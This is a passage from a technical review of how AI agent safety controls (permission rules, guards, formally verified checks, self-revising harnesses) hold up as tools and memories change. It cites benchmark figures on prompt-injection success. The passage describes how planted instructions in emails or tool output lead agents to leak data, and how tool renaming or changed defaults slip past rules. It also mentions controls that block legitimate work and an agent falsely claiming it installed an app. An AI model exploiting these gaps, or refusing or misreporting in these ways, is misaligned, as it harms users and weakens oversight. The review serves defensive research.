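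Shao and colleagues report that agents created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases and failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time. These figures measure how often dangerous tools enter a harness when the agent chooses them. They don't show how much protection the old controls lose, because they don't come from comparing the same agent before and after its tools change. The team also tested a program that rearranges the steps in an agent's workflow to improve its performance, and lists such rearrangement among the changes that can make an agent less safe.

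The coding result came from one agent on one test. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, repeated the before-and-after comparison for memory with seven models, on web browsing and simulated household tasks. The agents built up their memories only from harmless tasks, and the models' weights stayed the same. Attack success, here the share of harmful tasks on which the agent acted unsafely, rose in all 21 comparisons:

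| Test | Rise in attack success rate across the seven models |
|---|---|
| BrowserART (harmful requests to a web agent) | 6.0 to 14.0 points |
| Agent-SafetyBench (web-related cases) | 1.8 to 6.7 points |
| SafeAgentBench (harmful household instructions) | 3.3 to 11.9 points |

Safer models also got worse. Claude-4.5-Sonnet had the lowest initial attack success rate on BrowserART, 17%, but it rose to 23%. When the agents kept adding to their memories during the test, attack success jumped early and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level.

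Because the test was paired, Zhao and colleagues could look for the cause by reading the cases in which adding memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Some memories described actions that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something in a kitchen. Others held only generic steps for completing a task. The third cause was that a memory had corrected the format of the agent's output, so a harmful task that had failed only because of a formatting error now succeeded. This accounted for at most 17.4% of the cases on BrowserART, but between 17.9% and 38.9% on the household test.

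In this last group, the memories made the agent more competent without making it more willing to cause harm. The practical risk is the same, but the remedy may differ, because a stronger instruction to refuse will do little if only the agent's incompetence had been preventing the harm.

A longer prompt alone might also have weakened the effect of the models' safety training. To check this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 37% without memories, 51% with them and 38% with the extra instructions. The other models followed a similar pattern, so the content of the memories matters much more than their length. Retrieving more memories at a time also made GPT-4o less safe, even though they all came from harmless tasks.

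An agent's memory can make it too cautious as well as too willing, without anyone editing a control. Zhao and colleagues also let agents store experience from 50 harmful tasks alongside the harmless ones. When those memories included refusals, attack success rose much less, but GPT-4o completed noticeably fewer legitimate tasks.

Both memory studies mainly test whether the model itself refuses, with no permission rule or separate guard between the model and its tools. They show that safety training and written instructions can become less effective as a harness changes. An enforced permission rule might have stopped some of the same actions, so the increases in attack success may overstate the danger to an agent with such rules.

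### Fixed defences on unfamiliar tools

In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing what happens to binding controls when an agent's tools change. They mainly study a program that designs safety harnesses by learning from an agent's recorded failures. They ran it on AgentDojo, froze the resulting harness, and then used the harness on AgentDyn, whose tools and workflows were new to the program. They also ran CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT on both test sets. The table gives averages over three models, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2.

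| Controls | Utility, AgentDojo | Utility, AgentDyn | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 73.3% | 27.4% | 12.8% |
| CaMeL | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 75.3% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| DRIFT | 74.6% | 38.9% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harness designed on AgentDojo, then frozen | 82.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Agents without controls (top row) did about as well on AgentDyn as on AgentDojo, so the drop in utility in the rows below didn't happen because the new tasks were too hard for the models. By the subtraction given earlier, Progent didn't reduce utility on AgentDojo but reduced it by 63.6 points on AgentDyn. DRIFT's reduction rose from zero to 34.4 points, and CaMeL's rose from 30.5 to 73.3 points, which left it with no utility. CaMeL would have looked perfect on both test sets if only attack success had been measured.

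*AgentDyn* (Li et al.) explains how each of these defences fails. CaMeL's fixed program can't add a step that becomes necessary later, such as fetching a one-time login code from an email. Progent has more tools to judge (about 33 per task, compared with 20 in AgentDojo) and misjudges which ones the task needs. These mistakes accumulate over a long task until it blocks almost every useful tool. DRIFT can approve some departures from its original plan, which probably explains why it keeps more utility than CaMeL, but still depends too heavily on that plan.

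The figures for the three older defences come from a competing paper, *EvoSafeHarness*, in which Li and colleagues ported each defence to their own test software and used that version unchanged for every model and domain. Porting may have reduced CaMeL's performance. Its 41.0% utility on AgentDojo looks low, since *AgentDyn* describes its utility on that benchmark as high, though the two papers use different models. But the researchers knew the other two defences well, as one of them had helped to build DRIFT and another had helped to build Progent.

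But the ports can't be the main reason for the collapse, because Li and colleagues had already found it with the defences' official code. In their tests on AgentDyn, four models had utilities between 10.0% and 60.0% without a defence. With CaMeL, all four had zero utility. Utility ranged from 3.3% to 25.0% with Progent and from 11.7% to 36.7% with DRIFT. Chaowei Xiao is an author of *AgentDyn*, DRIFT and *EvoSafeHarness*, so this isn't a fully independent check, but a team that includes DRIFT's developers had little reason to make DRIFT look bad.

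The bottom row of the table is evidence that a change of tools doesn't always make old controls obsolete. The frozen harness blocked every attack in AgentDyn without reducing utility. Its utility was 1.7 points higher than with no defence, but that difference is too small to mean much, since it amounts to three tasks out of 180 if each model attempted the 60 user tasks once. Some of the difference may also come from how the test scores requests for confirmation. In one task, the undefended agent put a shirt in the user's shopping cart and asked before paying, while the agent in the frozen harness completed the purchase. The second agent scored better because the user had asked for the purchase, but some shops and customers would prefer the agent to ask first.

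A harness might survive a change of tools if its rules depend on what an action does rather than on which tool it calls. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li et al.) describes a counterexample from a telecoms test, produced by running the design program without its usual review for overly specific rules. This harness protected personal data only when the agent called `query_customer` or `query_account`. On the tasks used to design it, it scored 95 (utility minus attack success rate), ten points more than a harness designed with the review. On held-out tasks it scored 76.2, while the reviewed harness scored 85.2. Any new tool that returned the same data under another name would have bypassed the rule.

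The AgentDyn results mostly show old controls blocking legitimate work, but the same ports also let harm through in some settings. Li and colleagues tested them on three domains of DTap with five models. On file-system tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate of prompt injections from 49.1% to 20.6%, and DRIFT lowered it to 31.7%. On telecoms tasks, the defences made almost no difference. The rate was 34.9% without a defence, 35.4% with CaMeL and 34.5% with DRIFT. The harmful actions there used ordinary customer-service tools, so little about the calls themselves marked them as harmful. A company that added customer-service tools to a file assistant might find that a defence it trusted gave almost no protection for the new work.

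Safety training can also protect less in a new environment. *AgentDyn* tests Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injections. With the model unchanged, the attack success rate was 1.9% on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn, and utility under attack fell from about 80% to 53.4%.

Moving from AgentDojo to AgentDyn changes much more than the tools. The average task takes 7.1 steps instead of 3.5, and outside text now contains instructions that the agent needs to follow. The results therefore can't show how much of the lost utility comes from the new tools and how much from the longer, less predictable tasks. A company that adds one tool to an existing assistant makes a far smaller change and might see no collapse. A cleaner experiment would take one agent, add or alter a single tool, and repeat the same tasks under the same controls.

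No attack succeeded against the frozen harness, but it also needs a harder test. AgentDyn uses a standard attack that presents the planted instruction as an important message. Li and colleagues call their attacks relatively weak against the latest models, and think many newer models were probably trained on this template. Only 1.7% of the attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, one of the three models in the transfer test, even with no defence, so the harness had very little to prevent. A team testing its own update should write attacks aimed at the new tool. Otherwise, its old controls may look sound only because they haven't been tested.

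## Rewriting permission rules

Suppose the tests confirm that the office assistant can leak files through share links. The team must then rewrite its permission rule, and its main choice is whether to name a particular tool or describe what a tool does.

### Rules keyed to a tool or to its effect

The assistant's current rule refers to a tool by name:

```
forbid send_email when any recipient is outside the company
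```

The quickest repair is to add a similar rule for `create_share_link`. But the next tool that can send data, such as one that posts to a customer forum, will need a third rule, and someone will have to notice. A rule about the effect covers all of these tools:

```
forbid any call that makes company data available outside the company
```

Code can't apply this rule without knowing which calls have that effect, so the team also has to label its tools:

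| Tool | Effect | Who receives the data |
|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | Sends data | Every address in `to`, `cc` and `bcc` |
| `create_share_link` | Sends data | The chosen `audience` and every address in `notify`; anyone at all if the call omits `audience` |

If the company had used the effect-based rule from the start, the update would have required a new row in this table but no change to the rule. If nobody adds the row, the outcome depends on what the harness does with unlabelled tools:

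| Rules in force on the day of the update | Does a link to an outsider go through? | Does a link to a colleague go through? |
|---|---|---|
| Block outside email, allow everything else | Yes | Yes |
| Allow only the tools on a list | No | No |
| Block sending data outside; new tool labelled | No | Yes |
| Block sending data outside; new tool unlabelled, unlabelled tools allowed | Yes | Yes |
| Block sending data outside; new tool unlabelled, unlabelled tools blocked | No | No |

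A plain list of permitted tool names would also have stopped the leak, but it would have blocked harmless links between colleagues. Only the effect-based rule with a correct label stops the leak and still allows those links.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) makes a similar argument using a simulated world in which every tool declares its effect. A policy about effects is the same for a calendar and a shop, so it can carry over to unfamiliar tools if the model is shown their effects. According to the paper, labelling takes little work because each tool needs only one category, one flag and one pattern of affected data. A permission rule needs the same information, but code reads it instead of the model.

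The label also has to depend on the call's arguments. *TraceGrant* (2026) points out that an attacker who controls the arguments can change what a call does without changing the tool. For example, `create_share_link` can create a link for one colleague or for the whole internet, depending on its arguments.

### Getting the labels right

Effect-based rules move much of the upkeep from the rules to the tool labels, and a wrong label can do as much damage as a missing rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether a language model could label the tools. Three people used the names, descriptions and parameters of 120 tools from MCP servers to label what each could do, such as delete, send or spend. The model then labelled the same tools from the same information.

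The model matched the full set of human labels for 69% of the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine its instructions, and the main label for 90%. Across all 120 tools, the model got the full set right for 73%, and keyword matching did so for 43%. Yan then simulated rules that banned a given kind of action. The model's labels let through 14% of the tools that such a rule should have stopped, and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Asking the user about low-confidence labels reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model often assigned high confidence to wrong labels.

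Yan chose many of the tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so the error rate on an ordinary tool list may be lower. But none of the descriptions was deliberately misleading, and nobody ran the tools to check what they did. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, the action labels for five of them varied between runs. A team that uses a model to label tools should therefore save the labels and have a person check the labels for any tool that can send, delete or spend.

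Which model may change a label also matters. In *ToolFence* (2026), a model labels each tool's effects from descriptions that the operator controls, before the agent reads any outside material. The prompt that later grants permissions for a user's request is not allowed to set these labels. Software copies them from the saved list, so a mistake in granting permissions can't also relabel a dangerous tool as harmless.

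### Default denial, ceilings and expiring permissions

Even good labels leave some calls that no rule covers. Denying these calls by default protects the company from forgotten tools but can block a lot of work when tools are open-ended. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that refuses any call whose effect it can't determine. It refused 5,792 such calls on the DTap test set, and nearly half were general shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Allowing some of these commands safely takes continuing effort, because a team has to either replace the shell with narrower tools or work out what particular commands do.

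A fixed ceiling limits what later revisions can permit. If *C* is the set of calls that the ceiling permits and *P* is the set that the current rules permit, the harness runs only the calls in both, *P* ∩ *C*. A careless revision of *P* can then do only limited damage. However, some legitimate tasks fail even when the user approves them, until whoever controls the ceiling changes it. A ceiling needs updating less often than ordinary rules, but it can also go out of date. For example, a ceiling that only lists forbidden tools permits every tool added later.

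*Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that runs hard safety checks before applying ordinary rules and is designed to keep broad permissions from overriding restrictions on a particular run. Without that order, a general rule such as "allow file tools" could cancel a restriction limiting the run to one folder.

A team can also issue permissions for one task and let them expire. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant for access to a customer's usage dashboard. After she confirms the details, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The permission expires if the agent doesn't use it. If the connection fails and the agent repeats the identical request, it gets the original tracking number and doesn't create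 a second request.

Emily has to confirm again if she wants a different dashboard or more access. Longer tasks would need many confirmations, or someone would have to predict every permission the task needs at the start. But because permissions are short-lived, an updated tool inherits few of those granted before the update.

### Progent: a model that writes its agent's permissions

Progent has a language model write the rules for each task, because writing them by hand every time is impractical. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. The conditions can compare values, test whether a value is on a list or match text against a pattern. Each rule also has a fallback for refused calls, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks the rules that forbid calls to that tool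 before the rules that allow them.

The rules change as the agent learns more about its task. In the example of Alice's email, the initial rules allow only a search for that message. After the agent reads it, the model proposes rules for the mail and Slack tools that Alice's request needs. Once the agent finds the recipient's Slack handle, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. If the stranger's planted instruction then leads the model to propose a rule for `send_email`, the proposal still needs approval.

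Shi and colleagues split each update into two steps to limit the influence of planted text. The model first decides whether the latest tool call could require new rules, without seeing what the tool returned. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and drafts the rules. Planted text can affect the draft, so the solver then compares it with the current rules. With *A*(*P*) as the set of calls that the rules *P* allow, a draft *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

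*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Replacing one permission with another counts as an expansion, because the draft rules allow at least one call that the old rules did not. Expansions go to an approver, which the operator can set to refuse everything, accept everything, follow rules for particular tools or ask a person. In tests on AgentDojo, 6% of updates were expansions, so a human approver could have few updates to review.

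However, Shi and colleagues ran their main tests with every expansion approved automatically, to represent a careless user. The solver can't prevent anything in that mode, so the low attack success rate they report (1.0%) depends on the model drafting sensible rules and not on the limit placed on it. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

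*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead Progent to relax its rules when it updates them. The warning seems to concern an earlier version of Progent, since the paper's description of Progent's checks omits the solver comparison. The warning still applies when the approver accepts everything.

Real users may be closer to the careless approver than to the expert. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 60% of these excessive actions. Another group first set standing rules for reading private information, spending, sending and deleting, and blocked 40%. This group chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds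 of the excessive actions they were asked about.

The participants had no real money or data at stake, and the excessive actions came from the assistant itself rather than an attacker. Many of these actions were fairly mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat "requires approval" as equivalent to "blocked".

The solver also cannot detect changes in what a tool call does, because it compares only sets of calls. If the file service changes the default audience of `create_share_link` from colleagues to everyone, the rules allow the same calls as before, so the solver detects no expansion.

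Progent's ceiling also protects less than the paper's formula suggests. Shi and colleagues let a company write a generic policy *G*, which stays fixed during every task and takes priority over the task's own rules *P*. They state the guarantee as *A*(*G*, *P*) ⊆ *A*(*G*), meaning that *G* and *P* together allow nothing that *G* alone would not. But in their procedure, *P* decides whenever *G* has no rule for a call, so the procedure only guarantees that *P* can't restore a call that *G* explicitly forbids. If *G* forbids outside email and has no rule about share links, the model can still allow `create_share_link` for a task. To close this gap, the company would have to forbid each new tool by name or change the procedure so that it blocks any call that *G* has no rule for.

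### LeanGuard: from proposed call to proved decision

LeanGuard addresses a different weakness, that the program checking the rules may contain errors. Sankar and colleagues write its rules in Lean 4, a programming language that can also state and check mathematical proofs. In their main example, a customer of an online shop wants to exchange an item. An attacker plants a note in a tool's output to make it appear that the customer has already approved the exchange, and to send the price difference to the attacker's gift card.

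The model proposes the exchange as an ordinary tool call, and LeanGuard intercepts the call. A program called an adapter then reads the order, the customer's account and the available payment methods from the shop's database. LeanGuard also keeps a record of earlier calls. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so the claim in the planted note has no effect. LeanGuard accepts the customer's approval only once, and only if it matches this exact exchange and the current state of the order.

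LeanGuard applies the compiled rules to this evidence. A permit makes a kind of call possible, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules the call out. Conditions can refer to the past, for instance by requiring that the agent has read an order before changing it. The decision is

allow ⇔ at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and no check fails for lack of valid data.

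Here the customer hasn't confirmed and the gift card isn't on the account, so LeanGuard blocks the call. It tells the agent which rules failed and suggests asking the customer. If the customer confirms a corrected exchange, the new call passes. LeanGuard records the call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a one-time operation while its outcome is uncertain.

Sankar and colleagues prove that this decision procedure is correct for every policy and every history of events. They separately define each rule's meaning in a logic for statements about time, and prove that whenever the program returns "allow", the rules are satisfied under that definition. Lean checks the proof once, when someone builds the policy, so individual calls need no new proof. The proof rules out some bugs that ordinary testing could easily miss, such as a mistake in how the program combines two time limits.

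The proof does not show whether the company chose the right rules. It also assumes that the adapter reports the facts correctly and that every consequential call passes through LeanGuard. A changed tool can break those assumptions. In the DTap tests, LeanGuard relies on a reviewed contract for each tool, which states what a call with given arguments will do. Suppose the office assistant's contract for `create_share_link` states that a call that doesn't specify an audience shares the file with colleagues. If the file service starts making such links public, LeanGuard will still classify the call as internal and allow it. The proof remains valid, but the rule against sharing files with outsiders no longer prevents this call from doing so.

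LeanGuard handles some other changes better. It refuses a new tool that has no permit, and it refuses a call if a field it needs has disappeared from the database. A team will soon notice these refusals because they stop work. A change in a tool's behaviour may cause no refusals, but the team still has to revise the contract, even though the rule itself needs no change.

### What LeanGuard blocked

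Sankar and colleagues first tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agents carried out at least 33 calls that broke the formal rules, in 28 of 1,390 runs, without LeanGuard and none with it. The zero was guaranteed, because LeanGuard blocks every call that breaks the rules used for the count. One of the tested models also judged the runs against the original written policy. It found violations in 9.7% of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5% with it, but some of its verdicts were wrong.

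The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard refused calls without explanation. It was 70.9% when LeanGuard explained its refusals, and the remaining overall loss could be due to chance, but the loss on retail tasks was about eight points. The explanations also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, partly because agents retried refused calls less often.

On seven domains of DTap, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of harmful requests and other direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect prompt injections from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents had no permission to change anything in these tests, so LeanGuard blocked both harmful and legitimate changes. Part of the loss came from medical tasks that couldn't begin because LeanGuard blocked patient registration. Without the medical domain, completion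 still fell from 60.2% to 24.3%.

On telecoms tasks, which rarely required changes, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4% with no loss of legitimate work. This is the most encouraging result, but it mainly shows that a read-only agent can do read-only jobs safely. The DTap tests don't show how well LeanGuard would separate good changes from bad ones if the agents were permitted to make changes. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard had allowed no call that changed anything, and the harm was in the agent's text, such as a misreported bill.

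The policies also took a lot of work to write. The three τ²-bench policies have 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean, and DTap required 199 reviewed tool contracts. An AI tool drafted the τ²-bench policies and people corrected them. The reviewed policies then stayed fixed for the whole experiment, so the tests don't measure how much of this work a company would have to repeat after changing its tools.

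### Permission controls in current products

Three large companies now offer or have announced versions of these ideas:

| Product | Availability | What limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake's Restricted Session Scopes | General release | A ceiling on database privileges and roles |
| Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions | Announced in October 2026 | Permissions for one task, within organisation-wide policies |
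| Google's semantic governance policies | Preview | A language model's verdict on each proposed tool call |

Snowflake, a cloud database company, describes a permission ceiling that can only reduce what an agent may do with a user's account. Administrators can set one for a whole company or one user, and users can restrict their own sessions further. In Snowflake's example, agents may read data anywhere but write only to a test database, and they may not activate four powerful roles, including one that reveals personal information. The read and write limits depend on what an action does, so they also apply to databases created later. The role restriction is a list of names, so if a company creates a new role that reveals the same information, an agent whose user holds that role could presumably activate it until someone adds it to the list. The ceiling applies to an outside agent only if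 it identifies itself as an agent.

Microsoft announced its new agent controls on 19 October 2026, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026). Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* reports that under Dynamic Permissions an agent would start with no standing permission and receive only the access its task requires, never more than its user has. The permissions can shrink or expire as the task changes, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* adds that high-impact actions can require human approval. That report doesn't explain how the system determines what a task requires, the step where Progent's model made its worst mistakes on AgentDyn. Microsoft already documents a simpler limit for agent accounts, under which an agent can get permission to read one user's mailbox,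 for example, but not organisation-wide privileges.

Google's product is closer to a guard than a permission rule. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call*, a language model checks each proposed call against the user's request and company rules written in plain language, and the call is blocked if it fails either check. In Google's example, a rule allows unreleased financial results to go only to company addresses, so the system refuses an email to an outside investor. A rule like this could cover share links without anyone rewriting it, provided the model recognises that creating a link can send the results to someone. Google warns that verdicts may vary and recommends a trial run before enforcement. The system also doesn't check streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as they are generated.

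These descriptions explain what the products are meant to do, but they include no attack success rates or measurements of blocked work. Snowflake's account of its early customers describes how they configured the ceiling but not whether it prevented harm. Google recommends putting facts that a policy needs, such as the date of an earnings release, in the agent's system instructions. This creates a new dependency for a team to record, because someone who later shortens those instructions could delete the date and weaken the policy without editing it.

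## Repairing controls from recorded failures

Suppose a test of the office assistant ends with the price list on a public link. The trajectory includes the supplier's email, the planted line and the `create_share_link` call that the harness let through. An engineer could read it and rewrite a rule by hand. Two systems, SHE and EvoSafeHarness, instead have a language model read many trajectories and edit the controls. Both leave the agent's own model unchanged. SHE makes small repairs to an existing set of controls, while EvoSafeHarness searches for a new set for each model and kind of work.

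In both systems, the agent's tools stayed the same during the revisions. The results therefore show how well controls can be improved using evidence of attacks and mistakes, which is only part of what a team needs when its tools keep changing.

### Finding the part to repair

A failure at one step of a run may need a repair somewhere else. The price list leaked through a tool call, but the team could add a permission rule, correct the tool's effect label, reword the system prompt or improve the filter on incoming mail. Researchers call the search for the cause "failure attribution".

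Language models often can't find the step where a run went wrong. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), models that judged a whole trajectory at once found the failing step in only 2–4% of cases. Converting the trajectory into a structured graph beforehand raised this to 28–31%. *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, 2026) traces how each step depends on earlier ones and tests whether correcting a suspect step would have prevented the failure. Its best results were 46.0% on one set of failures and 29.1% on a harder set.

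Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DAAF*, studied how to choose which part of an agent to edit after a failure. Their customer-service agent had five replaceable parts, including an instruction, a policy text and a support procedure. They gave a language model the full trajectory and a description of each prepared replacement. It picked one that worked for 41% of the failures, barely better than the 37% expected from picking at random. A predictor trained on 5,280 runs with different combinations of replacements picked a working one 81% of the time. For these failures, which were unfinished tasks and not unsafe actions, testing replacements seems to be a much better guide to what to edit than reading about the failures.

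The replacements also affected one another. A replacement made on its own changed the outcome in 11% of tests, compared with 31% when other replacements could already be in place. A repair that seems useless on its own may therefore start to matter after someone edits another part.

A single failure can also be an accident. The system in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) merges diagnoses from several runs that share an underlying flaw before it edits anything.

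### SHE's four parts and its repair loop

Qu and colleagues divide SHE's controls into four parts with separate functions, so that a failure can lead to an edit in one part without affecting the others.

| Part | Contents | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | General instructions, such as treating tool outputs as data and not retrying a blocked action by another route | The model reads it |
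| Rule bank | Separate rules, each with a trigger, an intervention, an exemption for harmless cases and the trajectories behind it | The harness applies it to requests, incoming text, responses and proposed actions |
| Safety memory | Pairs of forbidden and permitted behaviour, drawn from failures that earlier edits didn't fix | The model reads it |
| Tool policy | Checks on tool calls, and detectors for problems in tool results and final answers | The harness applies it |

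In the main experiment, the agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and GPT-5.5 revised the controls. Each round used the same 15 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench. The agent attempted each task twice without an attack and twice under each of five kinds of attack, including planted instructions, tampered tools and false memories. This produced 180 trajectories per round.

The office leak can illustrate the next steps, although Qu and colleagues didn't test it. GPT-5.5 would first diagnose the failure by its harm (exposure of private data), entry point (retrieved content) and mechanism (the agent complied with tainted context). It would then choose which part to repair, probably the tool policy in this case. On the project's code page, Qu and colleagues describe sending each failure to the "smallest responsible artifact", although a failure that spans several jobs can go to more than one part. The edit has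 to name the part, the change and the evidence for it. Here, it might add a check that blocks `create_share_link` for outside recipients, with an exemption for colleagues.

Next comes a validity check for false improvements, such as an edit that removes a capability the agent needs or exploits a quirk of the scoring. If the edit passes, SHE tests the agent with it. With *S* for safety and *U* for utility, the edited controls *H*′ replace the current best controls *H* only if

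*S*(*H*′) > *S*(*H*) and *U*(*H*′) ≥ *U*(*H*).

If an edit is rejected, SHE restores the old controls and gives GPT-5.5 the edit and the reason for its rejection. A failure that persists for two rounds, or returns after a repair, becomes an entry in the safety memory.

SHE kept the edits from only five of its 20 rounds. Testing edits before accepting them matters because GPT-5.5 chooses which part to edit by reading trajectories, much like the language model that barely beat chance in Yuan and colleagues' study. With the test, a misdirected edit is more likely to waste a round than to weaken the controls.

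One accepted edit came from a run in which a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app. The agent searched for apps and eventually tried to install one. The initial tool policy blocked the installation, but the run still counted as a failure because the safety target for this task leaves installation to the user. GPT-5.5 added rules that let the agent recommend apps but not acquire them, and a detector for false claims by the agent that it had installed something.

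The user had asked for that installation, so a company whose assistant manages employees' phones might consider the new rule a fault. SHE learns whatever boundary its scoring implies, so a team has to make sure the scoring matches its safety policy. Qu and colleagues also recommend reviewing the generated policies before deploying them.

### How much revision added to SHE

The final test used the 185 tasks that remained from the first 200 in Agent-SafetyBench. None of them were used for revision, but they come from the same benchmark as the 15 revision tasks.

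| Controls | Attack success | Utility under attack | Unsafe behaviour without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 38.7% | 42.9% |
| Fixed SafeHarness | 17.1% | 31.6% | 42.8% |
| SHE before revision | 8.6% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| SHE after revision | 5.5% | 47.6% | 19.8% |

SHE lowered attack success by 29.1 points, of which 26 came from the initial controls and 3.1 from revision. Qu and colleagues emphasise that SHE's final rate is less than a third of SafeHarness's, but SHE's rate was already half of SafeHarness's before it learned from any failure. Most of the safety gain on this benchmark is therefore evidence for a good initial design.

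Revision apparently improved SHE most by letting the agent finish more legitimate tasks while under attack. The initial controls had reduced this utility under attack from 38.7% to 33.5%, and revision raised it to 47.6%. Against tampered tools, SafeHarness had a lower attack success rate than the revised SHE (4.9% versus 8.2%), but also much lower utility (14.1% versus 38.6%).

To find out which revisions mattered, Qu and colleagues reverted one part at a time to its initial version and left the other three revised.

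| Part returned to its initial version | Attack success | Utility under attack | Unsafe behaviour without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 47.6% | 19.8% |
| Rule bank | 6.4% | 47.2% | 19.8% |
| System prompt | 7.0% | 44.9% | 19.8% |
| Tool policy | 7.3% | 47.0% | 23.0% |
| Safety memory | 7.7% | 40.7% | 26.4% |

Every replacement made the agent less safe, so each part helped. The safety memory helped most, even though it can only influence the model. The four increases in attack success add up to 6.4 points, about twice the gain from revising all four parts together. Unless the difference is due to chance, the revised parts must depend on one another, much like the interacting replacements in Yuan and colleagues' study. The test shows that the edits were useful, but it can't show that the diagnoses identified the right parts to edit.

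The differences are also small. If all 185 tasks ran once under each of the five attacks, 3.1 points is about 29 of the 925 runs, and 0.9 points is about eight.

GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and judged the Agent-SafetyBench trajectories, so the controls might have been fitted to how it judges. When DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent's own model, wrote the edits instead, the attack success rate was even lower, at 4.3%, but utility under attack was only 40.4%. This makes it less likely that the gain depended on using one model for both jobs.

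AgentHarm is a better check because neither its tasks nor its judge, GPT-4o, was used in the revision. Its harm score measures how much of a harmful request the agent carries out. The score was 51.9% without controls, 19.8% with SHE's initial controls and 9.8% after revision, compared with 18.0% for SafeHarness. Revision therefore halved the remaining harm on unfamiliar tasks and accounts for all of SHE's advantage over SafeHarness on them. This is probably the strongest evidence that what SHE learned from its 15 tasks applies more generally.

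Revising controls doesn't always help. Qu and colleagues also tested a version of SafeHarness that adds skills learned from trajectories. Its attack success rate was higher than the fixed version's (19.6% vs. 17.1%), and its utility under attack was lower (25.4% vs. 31.6%). This version had learned from different data, so a poor match with the test may partly explain the result.

### EvoSafeHarness: a new set of controls for each deployment

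SHE edits its four parts but never changes the overall structure. In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li and colleagues let the program rewrite everything, including the code that decides which checks run and when. They argue that the right controls depend on both the model and the domain. Strict controls may greatly reduce a well-trained model's utility while adding little safety, but a weaker model may need them. Each domain also needs its own rules, since a check on file paths won't detect market manipulation.

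A language model called the designer writes each candidate. It works from a specification of the domain (the tools, the sources the agent can trust and the security requirements), lessons from DRIFT and CaMeL, and records of earlier candidates and their failures. Each candidate combines written policies for the agent's model and any guards with a program that can inspect, change or refuse tool calls.

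A language model acting as a critic then reviews the candidate. It receives the specification but not the test tasks or the designer's reasoning. It looks for an easy way around each rule, such as renaming a file or rewording an instruction. If it finds one, the designer has to repair the rule before testing begins.

In one finance search, the designer wrote a rule to stop an attacker from selling a customer's assets and then paying the money to an outside account. The critic noticed that the attacker could make the payment first, so the designer changed the rule to block whichever of the two actions came second. The test tasks didn't include a customer who sells shares to pay a genuine bill, so the tests couldn't measure how often the repaired rule would block legitimate payments.

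A candidate that passes the review goes through four stages of testing. The first checks that the code loads and leaves the protected parts of the system alone. The second runs three tasks, the third extends this to 12, and the fourth to 30. After 12 tasks, the search drops a candidate only if its score (utility minus attack success rate) is clearly more than ten points below the score with no defence. In a replay of 22 groups of candidates, this procedure used 43.6% fewer tokens than the original testing schedule and selected the same controls every time.

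Finally, an analyser turns the trajectories into notes for the designer. It groups successful attacks by the security requirement they violated and failed legitimate tasks by cause, and it records which changes helped. The designer also receives the combined score and separate results for utility and the two kinds of attack. When its budget runs out, the search returns the candidate with the highest score.

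### Results for 15 combinations of model and domain

Li and colleagues ran a separate search for each combination of five models and three DTap domains (file systems, finance and telecoms). Each domain had 60 tasks for the search and 100 held-out tasks for the final test. The table gives averages over all 15 combinations. Direct attacks are harmful requests from the user, and indirect attacks are prompt injections.

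| Controls | Utility | Direct attack success | Indirect attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 50.9% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 69.7% | 44.3% | 31.1% |
| DRIFT | 77.1% | 49.3% | 35.2% |
| Progent | 56.4% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8% | 12.6% | 7.4% |

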